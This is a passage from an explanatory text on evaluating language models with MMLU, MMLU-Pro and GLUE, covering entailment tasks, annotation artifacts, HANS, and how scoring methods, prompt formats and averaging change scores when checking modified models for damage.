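Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU, because the leading models had become difficult to tell apart. They gave MMLU to eight small open models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and removed the 5,886 questions (about 42% of the total) that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added mathematics, science and engineering problems from other sources, merged the subjects into 14 broader ones, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options so that each question had ten options instead of four.

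Experts reviewed the result and, in the questions taken from MMLU, found 350 incorrect answers and 1,953 options marked wrong that were right. Removing such options left 17% of the questions with fewer than ten options. The final test has 12,032 questions and a chance level of a little over 10%. Gema and colleagues report that some errors from the original MMLU remained after the review.

MMLU-Pro depends more on reasoning than the original MMLU does. On MMLU-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.5% when it answered at once and 72.6% when it first wrote out its reasoning. On the original MMLU, writing out the reasoning added only 1.5 points for GPT-4o and lowered the score of the much smaller Llama-3-8B from 66.6% to 62.7%. MMLU-Pro may therefore be better at detecting damage to step-by-step reasoning, but the model has to generate far more text per question.

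MMLU-Pro scores also depend less on the wording of the prompt than MMLU scores do. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts, MMLU scores generally varied by 4 to 5 points, and by almost 11 in the worst case, while MMLU-Pro scores usually varied by about 2. Keeping the prompt fixed in a damage check therefore matters more with MMLU.

However, the filtering removed many of the questions most useful for detecting damage in small models, because it discarded those that most small models got right. Llama-3-8B scores about 42 points above chance on MMLU but only about 25 above on MMLU-Pro, so its score has less room to fall on MMLU-Pro. The scoring method can also hide some damage, because the software picks an option at random when it finds no answer in a model's text. A model that has stopped giving usable answers therefore still scores about 10%.

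### Scores and use in 2026

By 2024, frontier models had little room to improve on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, most of its rivals in the first half of 2024 scored 86% or 87%, and GPT-4o reached 88.7% with written reasoning. The last few points are hard to gain without memorising the answer key because some questions are faulty. Comparable scores for 2026 frontier models are hard to find, and it is unclear how many developers still publish them. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), a study of how models process unfamiliar inputs, describes the original MMLU as too easy for state-of-the-art models and builds on MMLU-Pro instead.

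For small open models, however, Wang and colleagues measured about 66% for both Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B, and 78% for Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The average across the leaderboard models that Xie and colleagues studied works out at about 55%. These are all older models, and newer ones of the same size probably score higher.

Researchers still use MMLU to check modified models for damage. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) uses it to check whether safety training preserves general ability, together with tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and following instructions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which trains models to reproduce the spread of opinions in a population, runs all 14,042 questions before and after training. It also measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the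 answer letters, which can show that a model has become less certain of answers it still gets right.

MMLU is also still used to compare open models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports results on MMLU-Redux and on a version of MMLU in which the model reasons in writing before it answers.

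## What does GLUE test, and what is entailment?

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a collection of nine tasks about English sentences, with no four-option exam questions. In most tasks, the model reads one or two sentences and chooses between two labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The tasks require little academic knowledge. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled GLUE from existing datasets that language researchers considered interesting and difficult.

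Four of the nine tasks are about entailment, or about another problem rewritten to look like it.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

An entailment item consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if someone who read the premise would infer that the hypothesis is true. Suppose the premise is "Maria took the night train to Vienna because all the flights were full."

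- "Maria travelled to Vienna" is an entailment, because it follows from the premise.
- "Maria flew to Vienna" is a contradiction, because it cannot be true of the same journey.
- "Maria was going to Vienna to see her sister" is neutral. It may be true, but the premise gives no reason to think so.

The standard for entailment is what an ordinary reader would conclude, which is looser than logical proof. For example, it is logically possible that the train broke down on the way.

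For the largest entailment datasets, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how each worker received a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. This was a cheap way to produce hundreds of thousands of items, but it left clues to the answers in the wording.

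### The nine tasks

The test sizes below are rounded, except for WNLI.

| Task | What the model judges | Classes | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 2 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
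| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 2 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | None (a rating) | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 20,000 | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 2 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
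| RTE | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis | 2 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence is still true after a name replaces its pronoun | 2 | 146 | Accuracy |

MNLI takes its premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. Half of its test set comes from the same kinds of text as the training examples, and half comes from other kinds. GLUE's overall score gives every task equal weight in an average, so WNLI, with 146 items, counts as much as QQP, with 391,000.

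Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs have the same meaning, so a model that always answers "yes" is right 68% of the time. GLUE therefore also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds). For CoLA, GLUE uses the Matthews correlation, which compares the model's answers with the correct labels on a scale from −1 to 1. A model whose answers don't depend on the sentence scores about 0, however common each label is.

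F1 only partly solves the problem. A model that always answers "yes" on MRPC has 68% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 81%. One of the simple networks Wang and colleagues trained scored 69.3% accuracy and 79.4% F1 on this task, so it had learned almost nothing useful about paraphrases. A model that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero, although neither constant answer distinguishes paraphrases from other sentence pairs.

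### Other problems rewritten as sentence pairs

QNLI is adapted from SQuAD, in which the answer to each question is somewhere in a Wikipedia paragraph. Wang and colleagues paired each question with individual sentences from its paragraph, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. For the question "When did the bridge open?", the sentence "The first trams crossed it in 1894" may contain the answer, while "The bridge was closed when the museum opened" does not, even though it shares more words with the question.

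The QNLI pairs were chosen so that counting shared words would not be enough. Half come from questions where the sentence most similar to the question is not the one with the answer. In the other half, the sentence with the answer is the most similar, but another is nearly as similar. An early release of QNLI had a flaw that let models solve an easier problem, so the oldest published scores may not be comparable with later ones.

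WNLI is adapted from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. In "Anna forgave Ruth because she had lost the key", "she" is Ruth, so the sentence entails "Ruth had lost the key" but not "Anna had lost the key". If "forgave" becomes "apologised to", "she" is Anna and the labels swap. The grammar allows either reading, so the reader has to know why people forgive and why they apologise.

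The development set of WNLI sometimes repeats a hypothesis from the training set, but with a different premise and the opposite label. For example, "Ruth had lost the key" may be true in the training set but false in the development set, where it follows the sentence about apologising. A model that memorised the training examples will therefore get these items wrong. One network that Wang and colleagues trained on all nine tasks together scored 9.9% on the development set, far below the 50% or so expected from guessing.

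This makes the WNLI development set a poor choice for a damage check. If the original model has memorised the training examples, a modification that makes it forget them could raise the score. The official test set avoids this problem, but it is small, and 65% of its items are labelled "not entailed". No model in the GLUE paper scored higher on it than a model that always gives that answer would.

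### The diagnostic set

GLUE also includes about 1,100 handmade entailment items that do not count toward the score. Wang and colleagues wrote them to find out which features of language a model handles badly. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, edited them slightly to make pairs, and tagged each pair with the features it involves. The tags fall into four groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and world knowledge.

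Each pair appears in both directions, with either sentence as the premise. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence entails the first, since someone who has never seen a hummingbird has not seen one sitting still. The first does not entail the second, because the speaker may have seen many in flight. The sentences differ by only two words, so a model has to interpret the double negation correctly.

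Six language researchers labelled a sample of the pairs and averaged 0.80 on a three-label version of the Matthews correlation. The best model in the paper scored 0.28. Some models treated the removal of words as a sign of entailment even in negative sentences, where removing words often has the opposite effect.

Wang and colleagues intended the diagnostic set for analysing errors and comparing models with each other. They advise against comparing a model's scores across categories, and do not expect the results to reflect its performance in practice. The set would therefore suit comparing an original model with its modified version, one category at a time. A researcher would learn more from a fall confined to the logic items than from a small fall in the GLUE average. But with 1,100 items spread over dozens of phenomena, only a large change in any one of them would be distinguishable from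 noise.

### Getting the label without the premise

Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by training fastText, a simple program that classifies texts by the words and word pairs they contain, on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the items in SNLI, an older and larger dataset similar to MNLI that the GLUE paper recommends as extra training data. Always choosing the most common label would have given 34.3%. On the two halves of MNLI, fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

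The clues come from the habits of the crowd workers. To write a contradiction quickly, a worker can negate something in the premise, so words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" suggest contradiction. To write a neutral sentence, a worker can add a purpose or a reason. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its neutral hypothesis adds that she does it to provide for her family. To write an entailment, a worker can replace a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this. Their example rewrote two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and both words later turned out to be among the strongest signs of entailment.

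The length of a hypothesis is another clue to its label. In SNLI, half of the neutral hypotheses have nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. It gained the most on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and MNLI, where it scored about 55%. These were the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. On a pronoun task built like WNLI, the network gained nothing and scored 50%. That makes sense, because the true and false versions of a sentence differ only in which name replaces the pronoun. The weakness therefore affects some GLUE tasks much more than others.

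Despite these results, the full models of the time may still have used the premise. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 77.0% on the first half of MNLI, with 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. Its score on the hard items was well above guessing, so it was using the premise to some extent. Part of the gap between easy and hard items may have another cause, since items with obvious clues could be simpler in other ways.

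Like the shortcuts in RACE, these clues can hide damage to a modified model. If the model can no longer relate one sentence to another but still recognises the clues, its MNLI accuracy could stay above 50%, whereas guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

### Relying on shared words

A model can also read both sentences and still not work out what they mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned three rules of thumb:

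- A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- A premise entails any unbroken run of words within it. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- A premise entails any complete clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

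These rules work well on MNLI. In its training set, 2,158 items fit the first rule and 261 contradict it. A model that follows the rule will usually be right on these items, so training does little to make it learn a better method.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to distinguish use of the rules from real understanding. They wrote 30 sentence templates, ten for each rule, and generated 1,000 items from each template. The rule gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the rest. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but a reader would not expect it.

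They then tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google model that was among the best of its time. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS items where the rules work, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the items where the rules fail, it scored 16% for the rule about shared words, 4% for the rule about runs of words and 16% for the rule about clauses, although guessing would give 50%. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got every item wrong.

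The sentences are somewhat unnatural, and crowd workers also found them hard, averaging 76% accuracy. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on both labels (75% and 77%), so they were not making BERT's mistake of labeling nearly every pair as entailment.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 items built like those in HANS. Its HANS accuracy rose to almost 100% in every category, while its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Some of the improvement was specific to the templates. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the extra training, BERT did well on some of them and failed completely on others.

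The two versions of BERT had practically the same MNLI score, yet one accepted almost any hypothesis that reused the words of the premise and the other mostly did not. A modification could therefore shift a model from understanding sentences to matching words, and the MNLI score might not reveal it. HANS would reveal the shift if the researcher reports the two labels separately, because a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, but 100% on one label and 0% on the other.

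### Shortcuts and large language models

All these experiments used models trained specifically on entailment data, with hundreds of thousands of examples from which to learn the clues. It is less clear how far the findings apply to a large language model that answers from a prompt, without special training for the task. Its training text may have included the public entailment data. Even without having seen MNLI, it may use shared words as a clue, since a sentence that repeats part of another is often consistent with it.

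Later studies show that the clues are still there for models to use. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that saw only the SNLI hypotheses still relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to recognise contradictions. The training method in the title gives less weight to examples that are easy for such a model. It raised accuracy on the standard SNLI test by only 0.2 points, which again suggests that the test is a poor way to tell whether a model depends on the clues.

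The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) examined three such datasets and found that classifiers shown only the hypotheses again reached high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on the other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, so the models' writing probably shares patterns that differ somewhat from those in people's writing. These results do not show how language models behave when they take the test.

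### How models overtook GLUE

The best model in the 2018 GLUE paper averaged 70.0 over the nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019) had crowd workers do the tasks and estimated human performance at 87.1. By the middle of 2019, the leading systems had passed that score.

Several of GLUE's creators responded in 2019 with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks. It kept RTE and a version of the pronoun problem, and added tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Models passed its human baseline of 89.8 around the start of 2021.

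Neither result means that the models understood sentences as well as people do. The human figures come from crowd workers who had little practice at the tasks, while the models had trained on them extensively. McCoy and colleagues report that Nangia and Bowman found a human accuracy of 92% on MNLI. The human and BERT results were much further apart on HANS than on MNLI.

### From trained classifiers to prompts

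GLUE was designed for researchers to either fine-tune a model on each task (continue its training on that task's examples) or train one model on all the tasks together. MNLI has 393,000 training examples, CoLA has 8,500 and WNLI has only 634. The researchers then ran the model on the test items and uploaded its answers to the GLUE website, which graded them. Nobody had published the test labels for four of the tasks. The website accepted only two submissions a day, to stop people from tuning their systems to the hidden answers.

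Researchers who use GLUE to check for damage today usually don't train the model on the tasks first. They describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples, and read the label from the model's answer or from the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels. They often use only a few of the nine tasks, and generally choose items with public labels, such as the development sets, so they can grade the answers themselves. Those labels may already have been in the model's original training data.

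Skipping the training is sensible for a damage check, because thousands of training examples could repair the damage before the researcher measures it. A fine-tuned score therefore shows how well the modified model can relearn a task, while a prompted score shows what it can do now. But a prompted score can also fall because the model has trouble with the format, as with the moral scenarios questions in MMLU.

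The metric can change as well. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make thousands of successive edits to a model without ruining it. They check for damage with MMLU and five GLUE tasks (SST-2, MRPC, RTE, CoLA and MNLI). They report F1 for all five to keep the tasks on one scale, but acknowledge that GLUE normally uses the Matthews correlation for CoLA.

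For CoLA, this substitution can hide a serious loss. Suppose 700 of 1,000 sentences are grammatical. The original model accepts 560 of them and correctly rejects 210 of the 300 ungrammatical ones, which gives an F1 of 83.0% and a Matthews correlation of 0.48. After a modification, the model can no longer tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and accepts them all. Its F1 falls only to 82.4%, but its Matthews correlation falls to zero.

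The choice of metric matters less when a model breaks down completely. F1 scores fell close to zero within a few thousand edits with several of the older editing methods that Liu and colleagues tested, so F1 was enough to detect the collapse. F1 is a weaker measure of partial damage, particularly if the modification makes the model more inclined to answer "yes". A GLUE score from such a study also can't be compared with the human score of 87.1 or the scores of fine-tuned models from 2019, because the tasks, the metric and the way the model learned the task may all differ.

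## How do thousands of answers become one score?

To grade a model on a multiple-choice test, a program has to decide which option the model chose for each question. It then combines the results, more than 14,000 of them for MMLU, into a single score. Researchers do both steps in several ways, and the method can change the score a great deal. In 2023, one model scored 49% on MMLU with one program and 64% with another.

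### Reading the answer from probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Likelihood scoring takes the model's answer from these probabilities, so the model generates no text.

The simplest kind is letter scoring, the method Hendrycks and colleagues used for MMLU. After a prompt that lists the options and ends with "Answer:", the program picks the most probable of the four letters:

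choice = the letter *k* with the highest log *p*(*k* | *x*)

Here *x* is the prompt. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean higher probabilities.

Letter scoring compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model can be marked correct even if it would have written something else. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an article about conflicting MMLU scores, gives the example of a model whose most probable next token was "Zygote". Its answer still counted as correct because the right letter was more probable than the other three.

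Small details of the prompt matter. Many models have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it, so the probability of one answer may be spread over several tokens. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ended their prompts with an opening bracket to concentrate the probability on one token.

Full-text scoring instead measures how probable the wording of each option is as a continuation of the prompt. For an option *y* with *n* tokens, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a test of higher-level mathematics, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it:

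*L*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The option with the highest total log-probability is taken as the model's answer. Since every term in the total is negative, a long option tends to get a lower total than a short one, whether or not it is correct. Researchers therefore often divide the total by the number of tokens, *n*, which gives the average log-probability per token, *L*(*y* | *x*) / *n*.

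The two kinds of likelihood scoring can also use different prompts. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), the prompt for letter scoring contains all the options, but the prompt for full-text scoring contains only the question, so the model cannot compare the options or eliminate any. Other programs include the options in the prompt and then score the full text of each one.

Researchers can score GLUE tasks in the same ways, treating the labels as answer options. Label length matters here too, because "not entailment" has more tokens than "entailment".

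### Reading the answer from written text

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a response and the program searches it for an answer. This is often the only method available for commercial models, because their developers may not reveal token probabilities. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give this as a reason for having models write the letter of their answer in HELM, Stanford's evaluation software. Damage checks mostly involve open models, so researchers can usually choose between generated-answer and likelihood scoring. Kim and colleagues use likelihood scoring for multiple-choice tests and generated-answer scoring for the others.

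The rule for finding the answer in a model's response affects the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of measurements, Verma (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B solve 1,319 school mathematics problems, then graded the same responses with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.4%. Accepting only a number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

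Multiple-choice answers are easier to find than numbers, but the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of small models, warns that common evaluation programs can still miss correct answers in an unexpected format. Its own program takes the model's most probable next token. If that token is not a valid letter, the program uses the most probable of A, B, C and D.

### One question scored four ways

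The methods can choose different answers to the same question, such as the OpenBookQA question about which object lets the most heat travel through. The log-probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Option | Log-probability of the letter | Tokens in the text | Total for the text | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. a new pair of jeans | −3.0 | 5 | −9.5 | −1.9 |
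| B. a steel spoon in a cafeteria | −1.5 | 6 | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| C. a cotton candy | −1.9 | 3 | −8.4 | −2.8 |
| D. a cotton hat | −3.0 | 3 | −11.1 | −3.7 |

Letter scoring picks the spoon, which is correct. Full-text scoring without length correction picks the cotton candy, which is a short, familiar phrase. With length correction it picks the jeans, because "of jeans" is easy to predict after "a new pair", which raises the average. The correction removes the advantage of short options but not that of common phrases.

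Suppose the model's most probable next token is "The", with a log-probability of −0.8, which makes it about twice as probable as "B". If the model generates a full response, it answers that the steel spoon would carry heat best. A program that accepts only a letter finds none and marks the response wrong, although it is correct.

A modification can change any of these results separately. For example, making the model more likely to answer in full sentences can lower the generated-answer score without affecting letter scoring. A modification that changes which phrases the model assigns high probability can affect full-text scoring most.

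### How far implementations differ

In 2023, Hugging Face investigated why Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on its public leaderboard than in the paper that introduced them. The leaderboard used the EleutherAI harness, which then scored the full text of each answer, including its letter. Hugging Face ran eight models through the harness, the original MMLU code and HELM. The table shows the results for five of the models.

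| Model | Letter scoring (original code) | Written letter (HELM) | Full-text scoring (harness, January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B came first with full-text scoring and third with the other methods. Full-text scoring lowered the scores of the stronger models but raised those of the weaker ones, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into another. The prompts also differed a little. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added "Choices" before the options. The scoring method probably explains most of the gap, since HELM and the original code also had slightly different prompts but gave almost the same results.

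EleutherAI's harness has since adopted a procedure like the original one, which removed this discrepancy, but scores still depend on the set-up. Mai and Liang tested 25 models in 2024 with prompts as uniform as they could make them. Their results ranged from 5.0 points below the developer's own figure for Claude 2.1 to 1.8 points above it for Gemma 7B. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported. Some developers had used more favourable methods. Google's headline MMLU score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra came from a method that combined written reasoning with a rule for handling uncertain answers. The same model scored 83.7% with the usual five solved examples.

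In Verma's measurements, the Qwen3-14B model scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on 1,000 MMLU questions with three set-ups, two that used written answers and one that used likelihood scoring. It scored 21.1% with a fourth set-up, which applied letter scoring to a prompt in the model's chat format, with the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. According to Verma, the program looked for a letter at the very start of the reply, where the model was not reliably about to give one. The gap between letter scoring in the chat format and written answers was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. Verma did not establish why the models differed so much.

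Either method can give the higher score, depending on the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared the two on a cybersecurity test. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with likelihood scoring and 45.7% with written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with likelihood scoring and 85.9% with written answers, so the choice of method determined which model ranked higher.

A damage check runs both versions of the model through the same program, but these differences cancel only if the scoring method affects both versions equally. Training a model to behave like a chat assistant can change how it begins its replies, which letter scoring depends on. The comparisons above are between different models, not between a model before and after a modification, so they don't show how large this effect usually is, but they do show that it could be larger than the damage a researcher is looking for.

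Even the order of the solved examples can matter. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and got MMLU scores from 35.8% to 69.8%. This was one model and an unusually wide spread, but it is a good reason to keep both the examples and their order fixed.

### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

On MMLU, a model has to work out which option is correct and then find the letter that goes with it. People hardly notice the second step, but some language models can't do it.

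Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, by letter scoring and by the text of the answers.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model was hardly better than chance at picking the letter of the right answer but somewhat better, at 32%, at recognising its text. To check that the letters were the problem, the team made a test that required no factual knowledge. The prompt named a random token, and the model only had to choose the option containing it. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance. The smaller models therefore could not match an answer to its letter, and the 7-billion-parameter model had a little knowledge that letter scoring could not detect. GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B may have had the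 same difficulty in Hugging Face's comparison, where full-text scoring raised both from about chance to 33% or more.

The researchers also searched the 70-billion-parameter model for the parts that produce the letter, and found 45 components whose direct contributions accounted for most of the effect on the answer. Some were attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another. Some of these heads focused on the letter of the correct option and copied it to the output.

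If choosing a letter depends on a limited set of components, a modification that disrupts them could make the model's MMLU score collapse while leaving its academic knowledge intact. Lieberum and colleagues did not test this, and their explanation of the heads only partly held when they replaced A to D with random letters. Small models have also become much better at multiple-choice questions since Chinchilla. Still, this is easy to check, because a model that has lost only the ability to pick letters should keep most of its score when the program scores the text of the answers instead of the letters.

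### Option order and favourite letters

A model may also be biased towards certain letters or positions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked their models every MMLU question four times, with the correct answer at A, then B, C and D. Each run required 56,168 prompts. A model without this bias would score the same wherever the correct answer was placed.

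With five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study, scored 56.9 points higher when the answer was always A than when it was always B. Its largest gap between positions was 15.3 points without examples and 5.1 points when the researchers instead asked it to think step by step. Larger models varied less. For GPT-5.2, the largest gap was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. The solved examples can themselves bias a model toward a letter, for instance if too many of their correct answers have that letter.

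*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes such preferences mainly to the letters themselves. A model may give the token A a higher baseline probability than D, whatever the question. The position of an option also matters, but less consistently.

These preferences do not necessarily distort the overall score. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through all four positions in a test for teachers and found that some models avoided D. But the correct answers in the original test were spread almost evenly over the letters, and the score on it was very close to the average of the four versions. MMLU's answers are also spread fairly evenly, so a model that always answers A scores about 25%, like one that guesses.

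The modification may change which letter the model prefers, which complicates a damage check. Suppose the original model answers 80% of the questions correctly, whichever letter is correct. After the modification, it switches to A on a tenth of the questions for which it used to choose another letter. Correct answers at B, C and D made up 60 points of its score, so it loses 6 of them. It gains about half a point on questions where A happens to be right. Its score falls by about 5.5 points even though it may know as much as before.

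Researchers can detect this by counting how often each version of the model chooses each letter. In the example, the share of A answers would rise from a quarter to about a third. They can also repeat the test with the options in different orders, though this takes more computation.

### Format failure

A format failure occurs when a model's response contains no answer that the program can read. Mai and Liang gave Anthropic's Claude 3 models a prompt containing five solved examples with single-letter answers, but the models replied in full sentences until the researchers added an instruction to give only a letter. They attribute the full-sentence replies to the models' training to follow instructions. Damage checks often examine the effects of this kind of training, so format failures are likely to appear in them.

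If a program counts unreadable responses as wrong, the score is

score = *r* × *a*

where *r* is the share of responses with a readable answer and *a* is the accuracy among those. Take a model that always gives a readable answer and is right 80% of the time. If a modification makes three quarters of its responses unreadable without affecting the rest, its score falls to 0.25 × 80%, or 20%, which is less than it would get by guessing. This is why a score far below chance is a sign of format failure.

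A score above chance does not rule out format failure. If a quarter of the responses were unreadable, the score would be 60%, the same as if every response were readable but the model had lost a quarter of its correct answers. Researchers should report *r* and *a* separately. Even then, *a* may not reflect accuracy on the whole test, because the model may give short, readable answers mainly to easy questions.

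Evaluation programs usually stop a response after a fixed number of tokens, and a response cut off too early may contain no answer. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, 59% of its responses were cut off and it scored 51.6%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% were cut off and it scored 93.2%. A modification that makes a model write longer explanations could therefore lower its score even if the limit stays the same. Researchers can easily overlook this if they chose the limit to suit the original model.

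Likelihood scoring hides these failures because it always returns one of the options. The fallback rule in the *LFM2 Technical Report* has the same effect. This helps a researcher test whether the model still has the knowledge, but it is a disadvantage when testing whether people can still use it. A model that can no longer write a coherent sentence may still give the right letter the highest probability.

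The best solution is to score both models with both written answers and letter scoring, at least on a sample of items. If the modified model does much worse with written answers but about as well with letter scoring, the researcher should read some responses and look for format failures. If both scores fall by a similar amount, the model has more likely lost knowledge or the ability to choose the right letter. Scoring the full text of the options can help separate the two.

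### Micro- and macro-averages

Once every item has a result, there are two common ways to combine them. The micro-average is the share of all items that the model got right. The macro-average is the mean of the scores in the separate subjects:

micro-average = correct answers in all subjects / items in all subjects

macro-average = (score in subject 1 + … + score in subject *S*) / *S*

The micro-average weights each subject by its number of items, while the macro-average weights all subjects equally. If the score in one subject with *n* items falls by *d* points, the micro-average over *N* items falls by *d* × *n* / *N*, and the macro-average over *S* subjects falls by *d* / *S*.

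MMLU's 14,042 test questions cover 57 subjects, with between 100 and 1,534 questions in each, so the same loss of correct answers can have quite different effects on the average over all questions and the average of the subject scores.

| Loss | Fall in micro-average | Fall in macro-average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points in a subject with 100 items | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 points in professional law | 1.1 | 0.2 |
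| 10 points in all 13 humanities subjects | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 points in all 19 science and mathematics subjects | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The two averages can move in opposite directions. If the score on professional law rises by 5 points and the score on a 100-item subject falls by 30, the micro-average rises by 0.3 points and the macro-average falls by 0.4.

Hendrycks and colleagues report a micro-average, which they call average weighted accuracy. Papers and software don't always make clear which average they use. In 2023, ykoreeda reported in *MMLU reproducibility issue* that averaging the subject scores from the EleutherAI harness did not reproduce the main MMLU figure on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The difference could come from a micro-average or from some other processing of the results.

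Neither average is always better for a damage check. The macro-average is more sensitive to losses in small subjects, but it gives more weight to their random error. The micro-average is steadier, but more than a tenth of its weight comes from questions on American law. If the two averages change by clearly different amounts, the damage is probably uneven, and the researcher should look at the separate subjects. However, a 30-point loss in one small subject barely changes either average, so the two can agree even when a subject is damaged.

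RACE raises the same question on a smaller scale. If a researcher pools its 1,436 middle-school and 3,498 high-school test questions, the score is

RACE score = 0.29 × middle-school score + 0.71 × high-school score

A 10-point fall in the high-school part lowers this score by 7.1 points, and a 10-point fall in the middle-school part lowers it by 2.9. If the researcher gives the two parts equal weight, either fall lowers the score by 5 points. A program that runs only the high-school part would show the full 10-point fall in that part but would miss a fall in the middle-school part.

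### GLUE's average

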